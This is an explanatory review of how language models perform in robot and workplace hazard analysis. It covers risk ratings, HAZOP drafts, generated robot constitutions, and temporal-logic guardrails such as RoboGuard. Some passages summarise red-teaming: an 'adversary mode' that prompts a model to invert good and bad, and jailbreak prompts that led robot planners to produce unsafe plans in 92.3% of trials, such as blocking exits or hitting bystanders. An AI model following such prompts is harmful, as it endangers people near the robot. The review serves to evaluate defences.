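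Photographs are a harder test in one respect, because the request need not name the hazard. *Improving Construction Site Safety with Large Language Models* (La Fata, Barone and Cammarata, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 102 pictures of construction sites, half from the web and half from sites in Sicily. GPT-4o scored each scene from 0 (minimal hazard) to 1, then gave its reasons. Four safety professionals, each with 30 years' experience, rated the same pictures independently. An average score of 0.4 or more meant the scene needed action.

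GPT-4o missed 28 of the 92 scenes that needed action (30.4%). When it flagged a scene, it was right 94.1% of the time, but flagging every scene would have been right 90% of the time. Of the missed scenes, 26 had a score of 0.3, just below the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 would have caught them, but it would also have flagged nine of the ten scenes that the experts thought needed no action.

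In one of the Sicilian pictures, workers without helmets or gloves stood within the working area of a concrete pump. The experts gave the picture an average score of 0.69. GPT-4o gave it 0.3 and mentioned the workers' high-visibility vests and the fencing. La Fata and colleagues conclude that the model gave too much weight to reassuring details. In a photograph of the kitchen, a child latch that no longer closes might have the same effect.

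La Fata and colleagues also cite an experiment in which American civil engineering students looked for hazards in construction designs. Students who used ChatGPT 3.5 found about 40% more hazards than those who didn't.

### Text that only looks right

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping diagram from a process plant. Each model wrote complete HAZOP worksheets with no human help. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert-prepared worksheet, but only 19 to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which between 6 and 13 would be valid at those rates.

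HAZOP worksheets use similar vocabulary and phrasing, so a wrong one can look very much like a right one. For example, "the toddler can reach the pan handle" and "the toddler cannot reach the pan handle" are nearly identical as text, but only the first describes a hazard.

The worksheets also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. For the pasta pan, that would mean reminding a parent to watch the child, although limiting the arm's load would protect the child better. An engineer who accepts such a draft line by line could fill the register with the measures that ISO ranks lowest.

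Alenjareghi and colleagues report similarity scores alongside their safety results. Their best set-up scored 68.3 on BLEU and 72.0 on ROUGE-L, which both count shared words and phrases, and 90.0 on BERTScore, which compares meaning numerically. The 90.0 shows only that the text resembled the reference, so it does not support the hazard recall of 92%.

### Whether the ratings were correct

In Iyenghar's study, ChatGPT got 85% of the required performance levels right at first and 100% after expert feedback. The experts already had the published answers, and the procedure was to repeat the feedback until ChatGPT's answers matched those, so the 100% was more or less guaranteed.

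The follow-up prompts gave ChatGPT a list of safeguards for each machine and an instruction to reassess the risk. It lowered the required performance level for crushing by the gate from d to c, which was the correct rating. It made the same change for the transport vehicle hitting a worker and for the speed limit on the printing press, but both ratings had been right before. A required performance level reflects the risk without the safeguard, so adding the safeguard is no reason to lower it. ChatGPT may have lowered the ratings only because the wording seemed to suggest it, which happened to correct the gate's rating. If an installer asks a model to "reassess now that we have fitted the bumper switch", it could wrongly lower the kitchen's level e in the same way.

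*Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025), a larger test from Iyenghar's company, compared six models: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner. The models rated 100 scenarios that gave the severity, exposure and chance of escape in the standard's terms, and 100 that a safety engineer had written in everyday working language, with those facts only implied.

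With the standard's rules in the prompt, every model got at least 92% of the first set right. Without them, o3-mini got 45% right. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but left out the rules, scores ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 99% for GPT-5 mini. On the engineer's wording, several models got only about 55 to 60% right without the rules. Adding the rules raised Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek Reasoner to about 95%.

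The near-perfect scores on the first set come from a task close to a table lookup. When a scenario already states all three ratings, a few lines of code can read the level off the standard's chart every time. The study recommends using the model to extract the three ratings and then working out the level from the chart.

Adding similar past cases to the prompt helped some models and hurt others. On the engineer's wording, DeepSeek Reasoner fell to about 72%. In a typical error, the model took the judgment that escape was scarcely possible from a past case and applied it to a new case where it wasn't true. At the example sites, the opposite mistake could be more dangerous. A past case from a stockroom, where people can usually step aside, might lower the rating for a toddler.

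### Ratings by 2026 models

The models in the studies above are now out of date. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are several generations old, and the six models in the performance-level study date from 2025 or earlier. Current models may not fail in the same ways.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, though on cars instead of robots. It used 1,000 test cases from a set of 3,000 that certified engineers had analysed in industrial projects. In every case, the car produces drive force when it shouldn't. The models described the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rated exposure, severity and controllability (whether the driver or someone else could avoid the harm). A fixed table converts these ratings into a risk class. The lowest class, QM, requires only ordinary quality management,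 and classes A to D require increasingly strict safety measures.

The models were very good at naming the people at risk, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.978 out of 1. It scored 0.200 on the chain of events leading to the accident, and no other model did better. Some of this gap may be unfair to the models. In one example, the engineers' answer has the car going downhill, but the scenario as Wu and colleagues print it doesn't mention a slope. A model drafting a register for the kitchen would also lack a fact it needed if nobody had told it about the stool.

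The ratings were poor. In the scores below, 1 is perfect, and rare classes count as much as common ones. Each model received three solved examples first. The simple rules are a few if-then statements, such as one that assigns the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved.

| | Exposure | Severity | Controllability | Risk class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.214 | 0.514 | 0.216 | 0.261 |
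| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.210 | 0.456 | 0.171 | 0.238 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.210 | 0.393 | 0.127 | 0.208 |
| Simple rules | 0.113 | 0.444 | 0.145 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.5 had the best risk-class score of the nine models. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries, so the task is not entirely subjective, although they were checking existing answers rather than writing their own.

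Many of the errors came from misjudging controllability. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers thought the driver had a realistic chance of avoiding a collision and assigned class B. The model rated the situation as very hard to control, which made it class D. The bumper switch's level at the two example sites depended on the same kind of judgement.

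If a risk is underrated, nobody may take any measure against it, whereas overrating it wastes money. Given only the solved examples, the nine models together rated 14.9% of the cases in classes A to C as QM. This rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning. An engineer who reviewed only the high-rated rows to save time would miss these mistakes.

Stronger models have come out since and may do better. But on present evidence, the ratings that Fraunhofer's HARA Assistant suggests in its last phase need closer checking than the list of hazards.

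### Whether repeated drafts agree

If an engineer enters the same site description twice, the two drafts may differ. The performance-level study ran every condition five times, with randomness in the models' output switched off where the provider allowed it. Overall results still varied by about 3 to 5% either way, and individual scenarios could switch between right and wrong without changing the total. La Fata and colleagues ran each photograph only once, so they could not tell a consistent mistake from a chance one.

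Tetteh and colleagues built an STPA tool that limits what a model can leave out. The model first lists who or what controls the system and the commands they give. Ordinary code then creates four slots for each command, one for each way a command can be unsafe, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. For "cross the forklift lane", the model would have to address the case where the robot stops too soon. But the model writes the list of controllers freely, and if it omits the forklift driver, the code creates no slots for the driver's commands.

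They tested the tool on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, using four models and repeating the work with different random seeds. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation in the number of unsafe commands was at most 12% of the average, though the commands themselves may have differed between runs. The number varied far more between models. GPT-4o listed 45 unsafe commands per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Both are older models, and the counts don't show which list was better.

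Entries are hard to compare because models use different words for the same thing. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement when two models had only given the same controllers different names. Matching entries by meaning later found 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement than matching them by shared words. Tetteh and colleagues pass the remaining disagreements to the engineer instead of averaging them out. If one draft for the stockroom mentions a courier at the back door and the other doesn't, the supervisor can settle this in a minute.

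## Generating written rules from images and injury records

A model can also write a robot's rules directly, without first making a hazard table. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that does this on a large scale. It takes ordinary photographs, adds an imaginary danger to each and writes rules that would prevent the accident. The researchers expect rules built from many real scenes to cover unusual situations better than a few top-down principles, such as Asimov's laws.

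### From a photograph to a rule

The photographs are frames from RoboVQA, a collection of first-person videos in which one-armed robots and people wearing head-mounted cameras do everyday tasks. Staging real accidents would be dangerous, and the scenes are harmless, so two models add hazards to them.

1. **Pick an image.** The software takes a random frame of a home or office.
2. **Add a danger.** Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, suggests a change to the picture, such as a small child next to the robot. An image generator, Imagen 3, makes the change.
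3. **Write contexts and instructions.** Gemini 1.5 Pro describes several jobs that a robot might be doing in the new picture. For each job, it writes neutral, desirable and undesirable instructions.
4. **Write rules.** In the same answer, it writes rules that forbid the undesirable actions and encourage the desirable ones.

Whether an instruction is appropriate can depend on the robot's job. In one published example, the models put a chainsaw on a table. Picking it up to cut off a table leg is reasonable for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing away a family meal. Only one of the example's four rules mentions chainsaws: "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Another, about keeping a clear and organised workspace, could have come from almost any picture.

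### How the injury records come in

The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) collects reports from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals. Each report includes a short account of what happened. In one, a mother meant to give her ten-year-old daughter some liquid but gave her a teaspoon of synthetic dye.

Sermanet and colleagues used these records to write test questions. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro describe situations that could lead to injuries like those in the 338,265 cases for 2023, from the viewpoint of the victim or somebody nearby, such as a parent. One question describes a school custodian who has mopped a corridor just before pupils change classrooms. The model being tested has to judge whether leaving without putting up a warning sign would be undesirable. To make some questions harder, a model adds a fact that should reverse the correct answer.

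The method could also turn injury reports into rules, but the published constitutions based on real-world data came from the photographs alone. This keeps the injury questions reasonably separate from the rules they test but leaves an obvious source of rules unused. Even so, the parents could only learn from national records which injuries are common, not what is wrong in their own kitchen.

### Choosing among thousands of rules

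The photographs yield far more rules than fit comfortably in a robot's prompt. The simplest way to shorten the list is to keep a random selection. Another is to have a model find the main themes, write a small constitution for each and join them. One summary made this way reduced 765 rules to 306 lines under headings such as fire safety and electrical safety.

A third method, Auto-Merge, comes from *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a companion project that took its rules from a model's recollection of 824 works, mostly science fiction. A model checks candidate rules one at a time, rejects any with ethical problems, and compares the others with each rule already on the list. If two rules overlap, it keeps the more important one, and if a candidate overlaps with none, it adds the candidate to the list. At the end, the model sorts the rules by importance. In building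 one list of 128 rules, it rejected 1,446 candidates for overlap and 579 for ethical problems, and accepted about 6% of all candidates.

Auto-Merge could easily discard the details of a site. For example, "Don't put boxes in front of the emergency exit" overlaps with "keep the workspace safe", and a model may well consider the broader rule more important. Sermanet and colleagues print two merged lists based on images, nominally of 32 and 64 rules. The lists mention compost bins and live electrical wires, but neither mentions a child, a stove or an exit. They also still contain near-duplicates, such as several rules in the longer list about reporting hazards to a human.

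### Amending a rule with counterexamples

Rules written from a single scene often fail in others. To find these failures, a model generates a situation in which following the rule would give a bad result, then rewrites the rule to handle it. The software repeats this until the model finds no more counterexamples, and it ran up to ten rounds in the tests.

Asimov's First Law shows why this can help. A robot surgeon that may never injure a human being might refuse to make the first cut of a life-saving operation. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm, which would allow the surgery.

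The table below shows the whole process for one photograph of the example kitchen. The instruction about leaving the kitchen is adapted from a published example, and the other entries are invented.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | Hob off, worktop clear, cupboard under the sink closed |
| Added danger | Pot of boiling water on the hob with its handle sticking out |
| Context | Home robot is helping a parent cook |
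| Undesirable instruction | Leave the kitchen with the hob still on |
| Desirable instruction | Turn the pot handle towards the wall |
| Rule | Never leave a lit hob unattended |
| Auto-Merge | Rule overlaps with "deal with fire hazards promptly"; the model judges it more important and keeps it |
| Counterexample | Toddler falls in the hall while a pan is simmering |
| Amended rule | Never leave a lit hob unattended, unless someone elsewhere is in immediate danger; turn it off first if there is time |

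The amended rule is sensible and better than the original. But the boiling pot was never in the photograph, and the broken latch, which was there, looked closed. The process doesn't prompt the models to search for hazards already present, although their output may happen to include some. People doing a hazard analysis would start with those existing hazards.

### What the 84.3% measures

Sermanet and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare 339 constitutions, some written by people and others by models. For each question, the model received a constitution, a context, an instruction and sometimes an image, and answered whether the instruction violated the constitution. No robot carried out the instructions. "Alignment" is the percentage of the model's answers that agreed with people's votes on which instructions were undesirable, so guessing would score about 50%. All wrong answers counted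 equally, whether they concerned a burn or bad manners.

The best constitution had an alignment score of 84.3%, the average of 87.7% in normal mode and 80.9% in adversary mode. In adversary mode, the model was prompted to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying the constitution strictly. A high score in this mode suggests that the written rules account for much of the model's alignment, because it can't rely on its own judgement.

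| Rules given to the model | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two rules about acting as a good person would, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 rules from images, merged | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| 128 rules from images, chosen at random | 86.4% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| 128 rules from images, merged and amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
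| 128 rules from science fiction, merged and amended ten times | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.6% |

In normal mode, the best constitution beat having no constitution by about four points and Asimov's laws by less than three. The four-point gap may be partly due to how the question was worded. With no constitution to check against, the model was asked instead whether the instruction was undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this question is more ambiguous and puts the model at a disadvantage.

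Very short constitutions also did well. "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in normal mode, and the two amended rules about a good person scored higher than the 128 rules. Three words contain little information about kitchens, so the model probably got most of its ability to spot a bad instruction from its training. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, and written rules might help a current model more or less.

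Differences of a point or two are weak evidence. The benchmark has 1,140 human labels, and 789 of them come from a set with only 50 scenes. Choosing the best of 339 constitutions using the same questions used to rank them also favours one that scored well by chance.

The published scores don't establish that Auto-Merge improves constitutions, although Sermanet and colleagues say it leads to the most aligned ones. Before any amending, the 128 merged rules averaged 3.4 points lower than the 128 random ones. That gap may be due to chance, since two lists of 128 merged science-fiction rules, almost equal in length, averaged 77.3% and 81.7%. Sermanet and colleagues published no score for an amended version of the random list, so we can't tell whether merging contributed anything to the 84.3%.

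Written rules made a much bigger difference in adversary mode, which matters if someone has tampered with the robot's main model. Sermanet and colleagues also tested a second model as a checker on seven driving scenes in which an attacker had already tricked the main model into a dangerous command. The checker caught five of the seven with no constitution and all seven with one of the generated constitutions. Asking the checker to reason step by step and reminding it that the scene was real also raised the count to seven.

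There are other reasons to write down what a model already seems to have learned, even if doing so doesn't raise its score. A robot may run on a smaller model that has learned less about safety, and a shared constitution would hold different models to the same rules. People can also ask which rule the robot applied.

### Whether the rules fit a particular site

Sermanet and colleagues write that constitutions "can be automatically tailored to specific environments". In their main examples, a factory might add a rule that the robot freezes when people are around, while robots in a hospital may have to work close to people. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. That would be a nuisance in most homes, but they suggest a healthcare site might want it.

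These examples are plausible, but neither the main paper nor its appendices describe a test at a named factory, hospital or home, and as of December 2026 no such test appears to have been published. Sermanet and colleagues expect people to add the factory rule by hand. They offer their constitutions for research only, and expect each organisation to check that its own is suitable. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) still lists methods for learning common-sense limits from data among the techniques that robotics needs.

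The benchmark scores can't show whether tailoring works. The questions cover many different homes, offices, injuries and moral dilemmas, so a rule about one stockroom's emergency exit would hardly ever help. The science-fiction rules weren't based on any real site, yet their best average was within a point of the best score for rules from photographs. If details of real rooms mattered much on this test, the gap should have been wider. Sermanet and colleagues also found that a model could often judge an instruction in their largest image set without the image. They added a smaller, handmade set in which the answer depends on the image.

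A better test would compare a constitution generated from photographs of the stockroom with one generated from photographs of an unrelated warehouse. The forklift driver and the supervisor would write questions about the stockroom. If the two constitutions scored about the same, the stockroom photographs would have added little that was specific to the site.

### Specific rules and general rules

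The main argument for specific rules is that they leave less to interpretation. Sermanet and colleagues give the example "Do not exit the fenced area". A model can check whether an action breaks this rule without deciding what is good or bad, so an attacker who reverses the model's values should have less effect. Sermanet and colleagues found that longer constitutions generally did better in adversary mode, and they suggest that the specific information in them is the reason.

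But a longer constitution isn't necessarily more specific. The longest ones grew through amendment, and Sermanet and colleagues say that after ten rounds the rules tend to be general and wordy. One rule began as an instruction to do what you think you should do. By the tenth round it had grown from 63 characters to 535 and gained clauses about conflicting duties and harm to non-human life. It still didn't mention any particular place or object.

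The scores for their merged list of 32 rules from images show what happened as it grew.

| Rounds of amending | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| 1 | 5,813 | 84.4% | 69.5% |
| 2 | 9,852 | 83.8% | 72.1% |
| 5 | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 10 | 66,803 | 85.7% | 76.9% |

Most of the improvement in normal mode came in the first round, when the list doubled in length. By the tenth round, it was 22 times its original length, which is a lot for anyone to review. Amending can also lower a list's score, as it did for Asimov's Three Laws, which fell from 85.1% to 81.5% in normal mode after ten rounds.

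The effect of amending a site's rule depends on the rule. "Cleaning products go back in the cupboard under the sink, and the latch must click" fails if the latch is broken. An amended version, such as "keep cleaning products where children cannot get at them", would still protect the toddler, but the parent could no longer check it by listening for the click. In the stockroom, "put nothing down inside the floor markings" is already clear, and a list of exceptions would mainly give the robot reasons to block the exit. A site could reasonably keep both the specific rule and a general one for when circumstances change, and amend only the general one.

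Some systems write rules at a level in between. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) turns general principles into rules for the objects present, with one shared rule for similar objects. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), a language model converts 20 safety principles into 14 rules about situations and six about timing, using categories such as "flammable" and "heat source". Such a rule could cover the tea towel above the lit hob even if nobody had thought of tea towels, but not the latch, because the problem there is the condition of one particular object.

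A well-written site rule is also of little use if the robot can't follow it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes filters trained to adjust a robot's behaviour to limits stated in words. The filters reduced violations, but their training carried over only partly to new limits of the same general kinds, so whoever adds a rule about the floor markings should test whether the robot follows it.

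### Rules from a site's own incidents

A site's accidents and near misses can supply its history, which photographs from elsewhere can't. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that writes a new rule after each incident. A model checks after each of the robot's actions whether something has gone wrong. If it has, the robot makes the scene safe and abandons its task. The model then writes a rule describing the risky behaviour, and the software blocks later plans that match the rule.

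Xiao and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 controlling a robot in simulated household tasks, and 143 of the tasks led to an incident. The system detected all 143, and in 138 cases it wrote a rule that stopped the incident from recurring. It raised no false alarms on 50 safe tasks chosen to resemble the dangerous ones. In one pair, the robot puts either a fork or a potato in the microwave.

These are good results, but people had written the detection rules using the benchmark's own hazard categories, so the system was set up to detect the right kinds of accident from the start. In a separate test, GPT-5 wrote the rules from descriptions of the robot and examples. With those rules, the system detected 96% of incidents and prevented a repeat of about 90% of those it detected.

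Some of the rules GPT-5 wrote were too specific, and others were too general. A rule against putting a metal fork in the microwave wouldn't cover other dangerous objects. The rule "Microwave may cause a fire hazard" doesn't identify the dangerous action and could stop someone from heating soup. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check and correct generated rules.

The bigger limitation is that rules from incidents can only be written after something goes wrong. That may be acceptable when the robot leaves a box in front of the emergency exit, because the supervisor can find it at the start of the next shift and nobody gets hurt unless there is a fire in the meantime. It is not acceptable when the robot could spill a pan of boiling water on someone, so these rules can add to a hazard analysis but not replace it.

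### Rules from corrections and demonstrations

A robot can also learn from corrections before anything goes wrong. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores written rules for tabletop tasks, such as moving liquids near electronics. A small trained model selects the rules that apply to the task and scene, and a planner uses them to write a plan. A second model, the inspector, checks the plan. If it finds a problem, it corrects the set of rules and the planner tries again. After three failures, the robot asks a person for help.

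When the inspector proposes a rule that isn't in the store, another model reviews the correction. If it approves, the rule is added without needing a person's approval. The inspector can also remove a selected rule as inappropriate, and an approved removal trains the system not to select that rule in similar situations. Such removals could be a problem for site rules whose reasons aren't visible. For example, if a parent has told the robot not to use the cupboard under the sink because the latch is broken, an inspector that sees only a closed cupboard may treat the rule as unnecessary.

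Other systems learn from people's corrections. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants watched a simulated robot arm and typed corrections to make it follow a preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm. The system learned the preferences, but the researchers had chosen them in advance, so participants didn't have to notice a hazard themselves. The result is also a reward function, which scores the robot's behaviour numerically, and not a sentence that someone could copy into a hazard register. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) uses more readable symbolic rules, linked to camera input.

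*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a robot that saves people's corrections in skill files and can reuse them on a related task. If the robot fails to stand a cup upright, someone might type "grasp the cup from the top", and the saved skill may then help it stand a box on a shelf. The corrections in this experiment were about completing tasks, not avoiding injuries, but a parent could correct the robot in the same way by saying "not that shelf, she can reach it with her stool". This correction includes a fact about the kitchen that the photograph didn't show, and it would fit easily into the register.

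## Turning general rules into limits for the scene the robot sees

A constitution generated from photographs is written before the robot arrives, so it can't mention the storekeeper crouching in the first aisle this morning. A model also has to interpret its English sentences during every task. RoboGuard, the system described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), instead rewrites a few general rules as logical formulas about the places and people around the robot at that moment. Ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against the formulas.

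### From general rules to a checked plan

In the example stockroom, RoboGuard would work like this:

1. **The designer sets the rules and describes the robot.** This happens once, before the robot starts work. The researchers used three rules in their tests: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The description lists the commands the robot accepts, such as "go to" followed by the name of a place.
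2. **The robot supplies its world model as a graph.** Each place and each object is a point. A line between two places means the robot can drive from one to the other, and a line between an object and a place means it can get at the object from there. Here the graph would link the storekeeper to aisle 1 and the forklift to the lane.
3. **A separate model applies the rules to the graph.** It takes them one at a time, writes out its reasoning and produces a formula for each. This model never receives the user's request, so a misleading request can't influence it.
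4. **Software joins the formulas with "and".** The robot has to satisfy all of them.
5. **Software checks the plan.** The robot's main model has proposed a series of actions. The software turns the joined formula into an automaton, a set of states with arrows between them, and follows the plan through it action by action. If the plan finishes in an acceptable state, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot falls back on the safety formula alone.

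The RoboGuard team describes the result as following the user's preferences as far as safety permits. But the published algorithm accepts or rejects a plan as a whole. If one step in a ten-step plan for restocking the shelves left a box by the exit, the algorithm would reject all ten steps.

The software repeats the check while the robot works, so it could also reject a plan already under way. If this happens in the forklift lane, the fallback should not be to stop, because a robot stopped in the lane is the hazard listed in row S-04 of the register.

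### "Always", "eventually" and "not"

RoboGuard's formulas are in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over a series of steps. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing household robots against such formulas, uses the letters G for "always" and F for "eventually". Combined with "not" and "if", these two operators can express many site rules.

| Formula | Read as | True when |
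|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p holds now and at every later step |
| F p | eventually p | p holds now or at some later step |
| ¬p | not p | p does not hold |
| p → q | if p, then q | q holds, or p does not |

The site rule in row S-03, against putting anything down inside the floor markings, becomes G ¬put_down(exit_zone), which means that the robot does not put anything down in the exit zone at any step. For the storekeeper in the first aisle, RoboGuard might write G ¬go_to(aisle_1) to keep the robot out of that aisle.

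RoboGuard builds its formulas from the actions the robot can take with the places and objects in its graph. It writes new formulas when the graph changes, so a formula can say "always" even when it concerns someone who will be gone in five minutes. In one run on a real wheeled robot, the graph was empty at first and RoboGuard set no limits. Once the robot had found a person, RoboGuard wrote a formula that kept the robot from driving into them. A person the robot hasn't detected gets no such protection, and nobody is likely to review a formula that lasts only a few seconds.

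### A rule with no deadline

One of the RoboGuard team's example rules requires a robot that goes to a doorway to leave it eventually. This is more practical than banning the robot from doorways, because it has to pass through them. The rule could be written as G (at(doorway) → F ¬at(doorway)).

Now suppose the doorway is the stockroom's emergency exit. The robot stops in it, waits for an hour and drives away. Nobody could have got out past it during that hour, yet it has obeyed the rule. A plan that ends with the robot still in the doorway would break the rule. But the software can't report a breach while the robot is standing there, because the robot might still leave.

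*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) defines a safety formula as one where every violation shows up after a limited number of steps and nothing later can undo it. "Never put anything down here" meets this definition, but "eventually leave" doesn't.

Adding a time limit repairs the rule: G (at(doorway) → F≤30s ¬at(doorway)). Whenever the robot is in the doorway, it must leave within 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it has broken the rule and the software can act. Counting actions instead of seconds would be simpler but less effective, as these four plans show.

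| Plan | Eventually leave | Leave within two actions | Leave within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the doorway, then out to the yard | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Go to the doorway, wait an hour, go to the charging dock | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
| Go to the doorway and stay there | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Go to the doorway, wait 20 seconds, back into the aisle, repeat for an hour | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

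The last plan blocks the exit for most of an hour and passes every version of the rule. A supervisor who thought of this plan would probably forbid waiting in the doorway at all and keep the time limit in case the robot gets stuck. The supervisor would also have to choose that limit, because thirty seconds is an invented figure and the right one depends on how many people work in the stockroom and how fast a fire there could spread.

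Timed rules are harder to test than untimed ones because they need an extended formal language, such as metric temporal logic, and a simulator that keeps accurate time and schedules events. *SENTINEL* leaves them out because current household simulators do neither. A developer who adds a 30-second limit may therefore have to test it on a real robot. RoboGuard's design allows for other formal languages, but its published tests used an untimed one.

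### What the RoboGuard tests showed

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, entering a keep-out area, knocking a shelf onto a bystander and running into someone. They wrote ten versions of the request for each behaviour and tried each version in a small indoor, a large indoor and an outdoor setting, adding or removing places and objects at random, for a total of 210 trials per condition. In the main comparison, they used prompts designed to overcome the planner's own safeguards against doing harm.

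The planner produced an unsafe plan in 92.3% of these trials without RoboGuard and in 2.3% with it. RoboGuard didn't block any of the safe tasks, which involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. On the real robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests and again allowed every safe task.

The 92.3% is a worst case by design. When the researchers made the same harmful requests plainly, the planner followed only 1.3% of them without RoboGuard and 0.2% with it. These figures are little help in estimating how often a robot would hurt someone by accident, because the usual trouble in the stockroom and the kitchen is a well-meant request such as "put this on the shelf", and the test set had few of those. The safe tasks in these trials were clearly safe, so the perfect score doesn't show how RoboGuard would handle a borderline one.

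In the office-building trials, unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model had to produce its formulas without the written reasoning in step 3. Without that reasoning, it missed some rules and got others wrong. Adding randomness to the model's output raised the rate further, to 25.7%, but made no difference when the model reasoned in writing. The trials used GPT-4o, and a current model may depend less on written reasoning.

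### What the guarantee covers

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues prove that the plan that comes out of the check will satisfy the safety formula, whatever plan the main model proposes. As they point out, the robot's safety still depends on how well the formula matches what the designer meant by safety. Its safety also depends on an accurate world model.

They therefore trace the remaining failures to the model that writes the formulas. It tended to miss complicated rules, such as those about the order of events, and rules that depended on a less obvious use of an object. In some trials, for example, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

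A formula can also be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. Suppose the supervisor's rule is "don't block the exit". A model might turn it into any of these:

| Formula | Effect |
|---|---|
| G ¬go_to(exit) | The robot can never use the door, even for a delivery |
| ¬G at(exit) | The robot must be somewhere else at least once, and can otherwise stay all day |
| G (go_to(exit) → F ¬go_to(exit)) | Waiting in the doorway counts as no longer going there, so the robot can stay |
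| G ¬put_down(loading_door) | Right rule, wrong door |
| G ¬put_down(exit_zone) | No boxes by the exit, but the robot itself can park there |

The automaton would enforce all five equally strictly. The supervisor could spot the wrong door from the name alone, but would need some knowledge of the logic to notice that "not always" has replaced "always not".

### How often generated limits are right

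Brunke's group at the Technical University of Munich measured this step separately for a robot arm in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's standard example, the arm shouldn't carry a cup of water over a laptop but can freely carry a dry sponge over it. A model receives the names of the held object and each object in the scene. It outputs whether any position relative to a scene object is unsafe, whether the arm should approach that object with extra caution, and whether the held object has to stay upright.

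Software converts the answers into geometry. "Above the laptop" becomes a column of forbidden space from the laptop to the top of the arm's working area. The software then changes each movement command only as much as needed to keep the gripper out of the column. The same method could stop the kitchen robot from carrying a tea towel across the lit hob.

Brunke and colleagues compared GPT-4o's limits with a reference list of more than 50. When they asked for all the limits in a scene at once, the model found 78% of the listed limits, but only 29% of its proposed limits were on the list. Asking about one pair of objects at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%. Most of the remaining errors were unnecessary limits, which would make the arm clumsy more often than dangerous. The team adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so results in a new kitchen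 could be worse.

With the limits in force, the arm violated none of them in 40 test movements. With an ordinary collision filter, it violated limits about 65% of the time when it carried water around a pile of books. Zero violations is a good result for the control software, but the count includes only limits that the model generated. If the model had overlooked the laptop, carrying water over it would not have counted as a violation. Everything in the scenes except the object in the gripper also stayed still, so the tests did not cover anything that moves on its own, such as a toddler.

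CORE, the camera-based system behind the forklift and traffic-cone examples, allows a more direct comparison of general and specific rules. Its model identifies regions to avoid in the camera image, such as the area around a wet-floor sign or the gap between two cones. Software then marks these regions on a grid map as the robot moves. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues ran 30 simulated tasks in which the robot's normal controller would have taken it somewhere unsafe.

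| Source of the rules | Unsafe tasks handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Correct rules for the scene, supplied in advance | 29 of 30 |
| CORE, from the camera during the task | 28 of 30 |
| General rules, written by a model before it saw the scene | 5 of 30 |
| None, only obstacle avoidance | 0 of 30 |

The general rules, which covered things like "hazard indicators", worked only where the scene had an obvious sign. This is good evidence that a robot needs rules for the scene it is in. The evidence on whether people or models should write those rules is much weaker, because the results for CORE and the supplied rules differed by one trial. The tasks also came from three types of hazard that the researchers chose beforehand and built into CORE's vocabulary.

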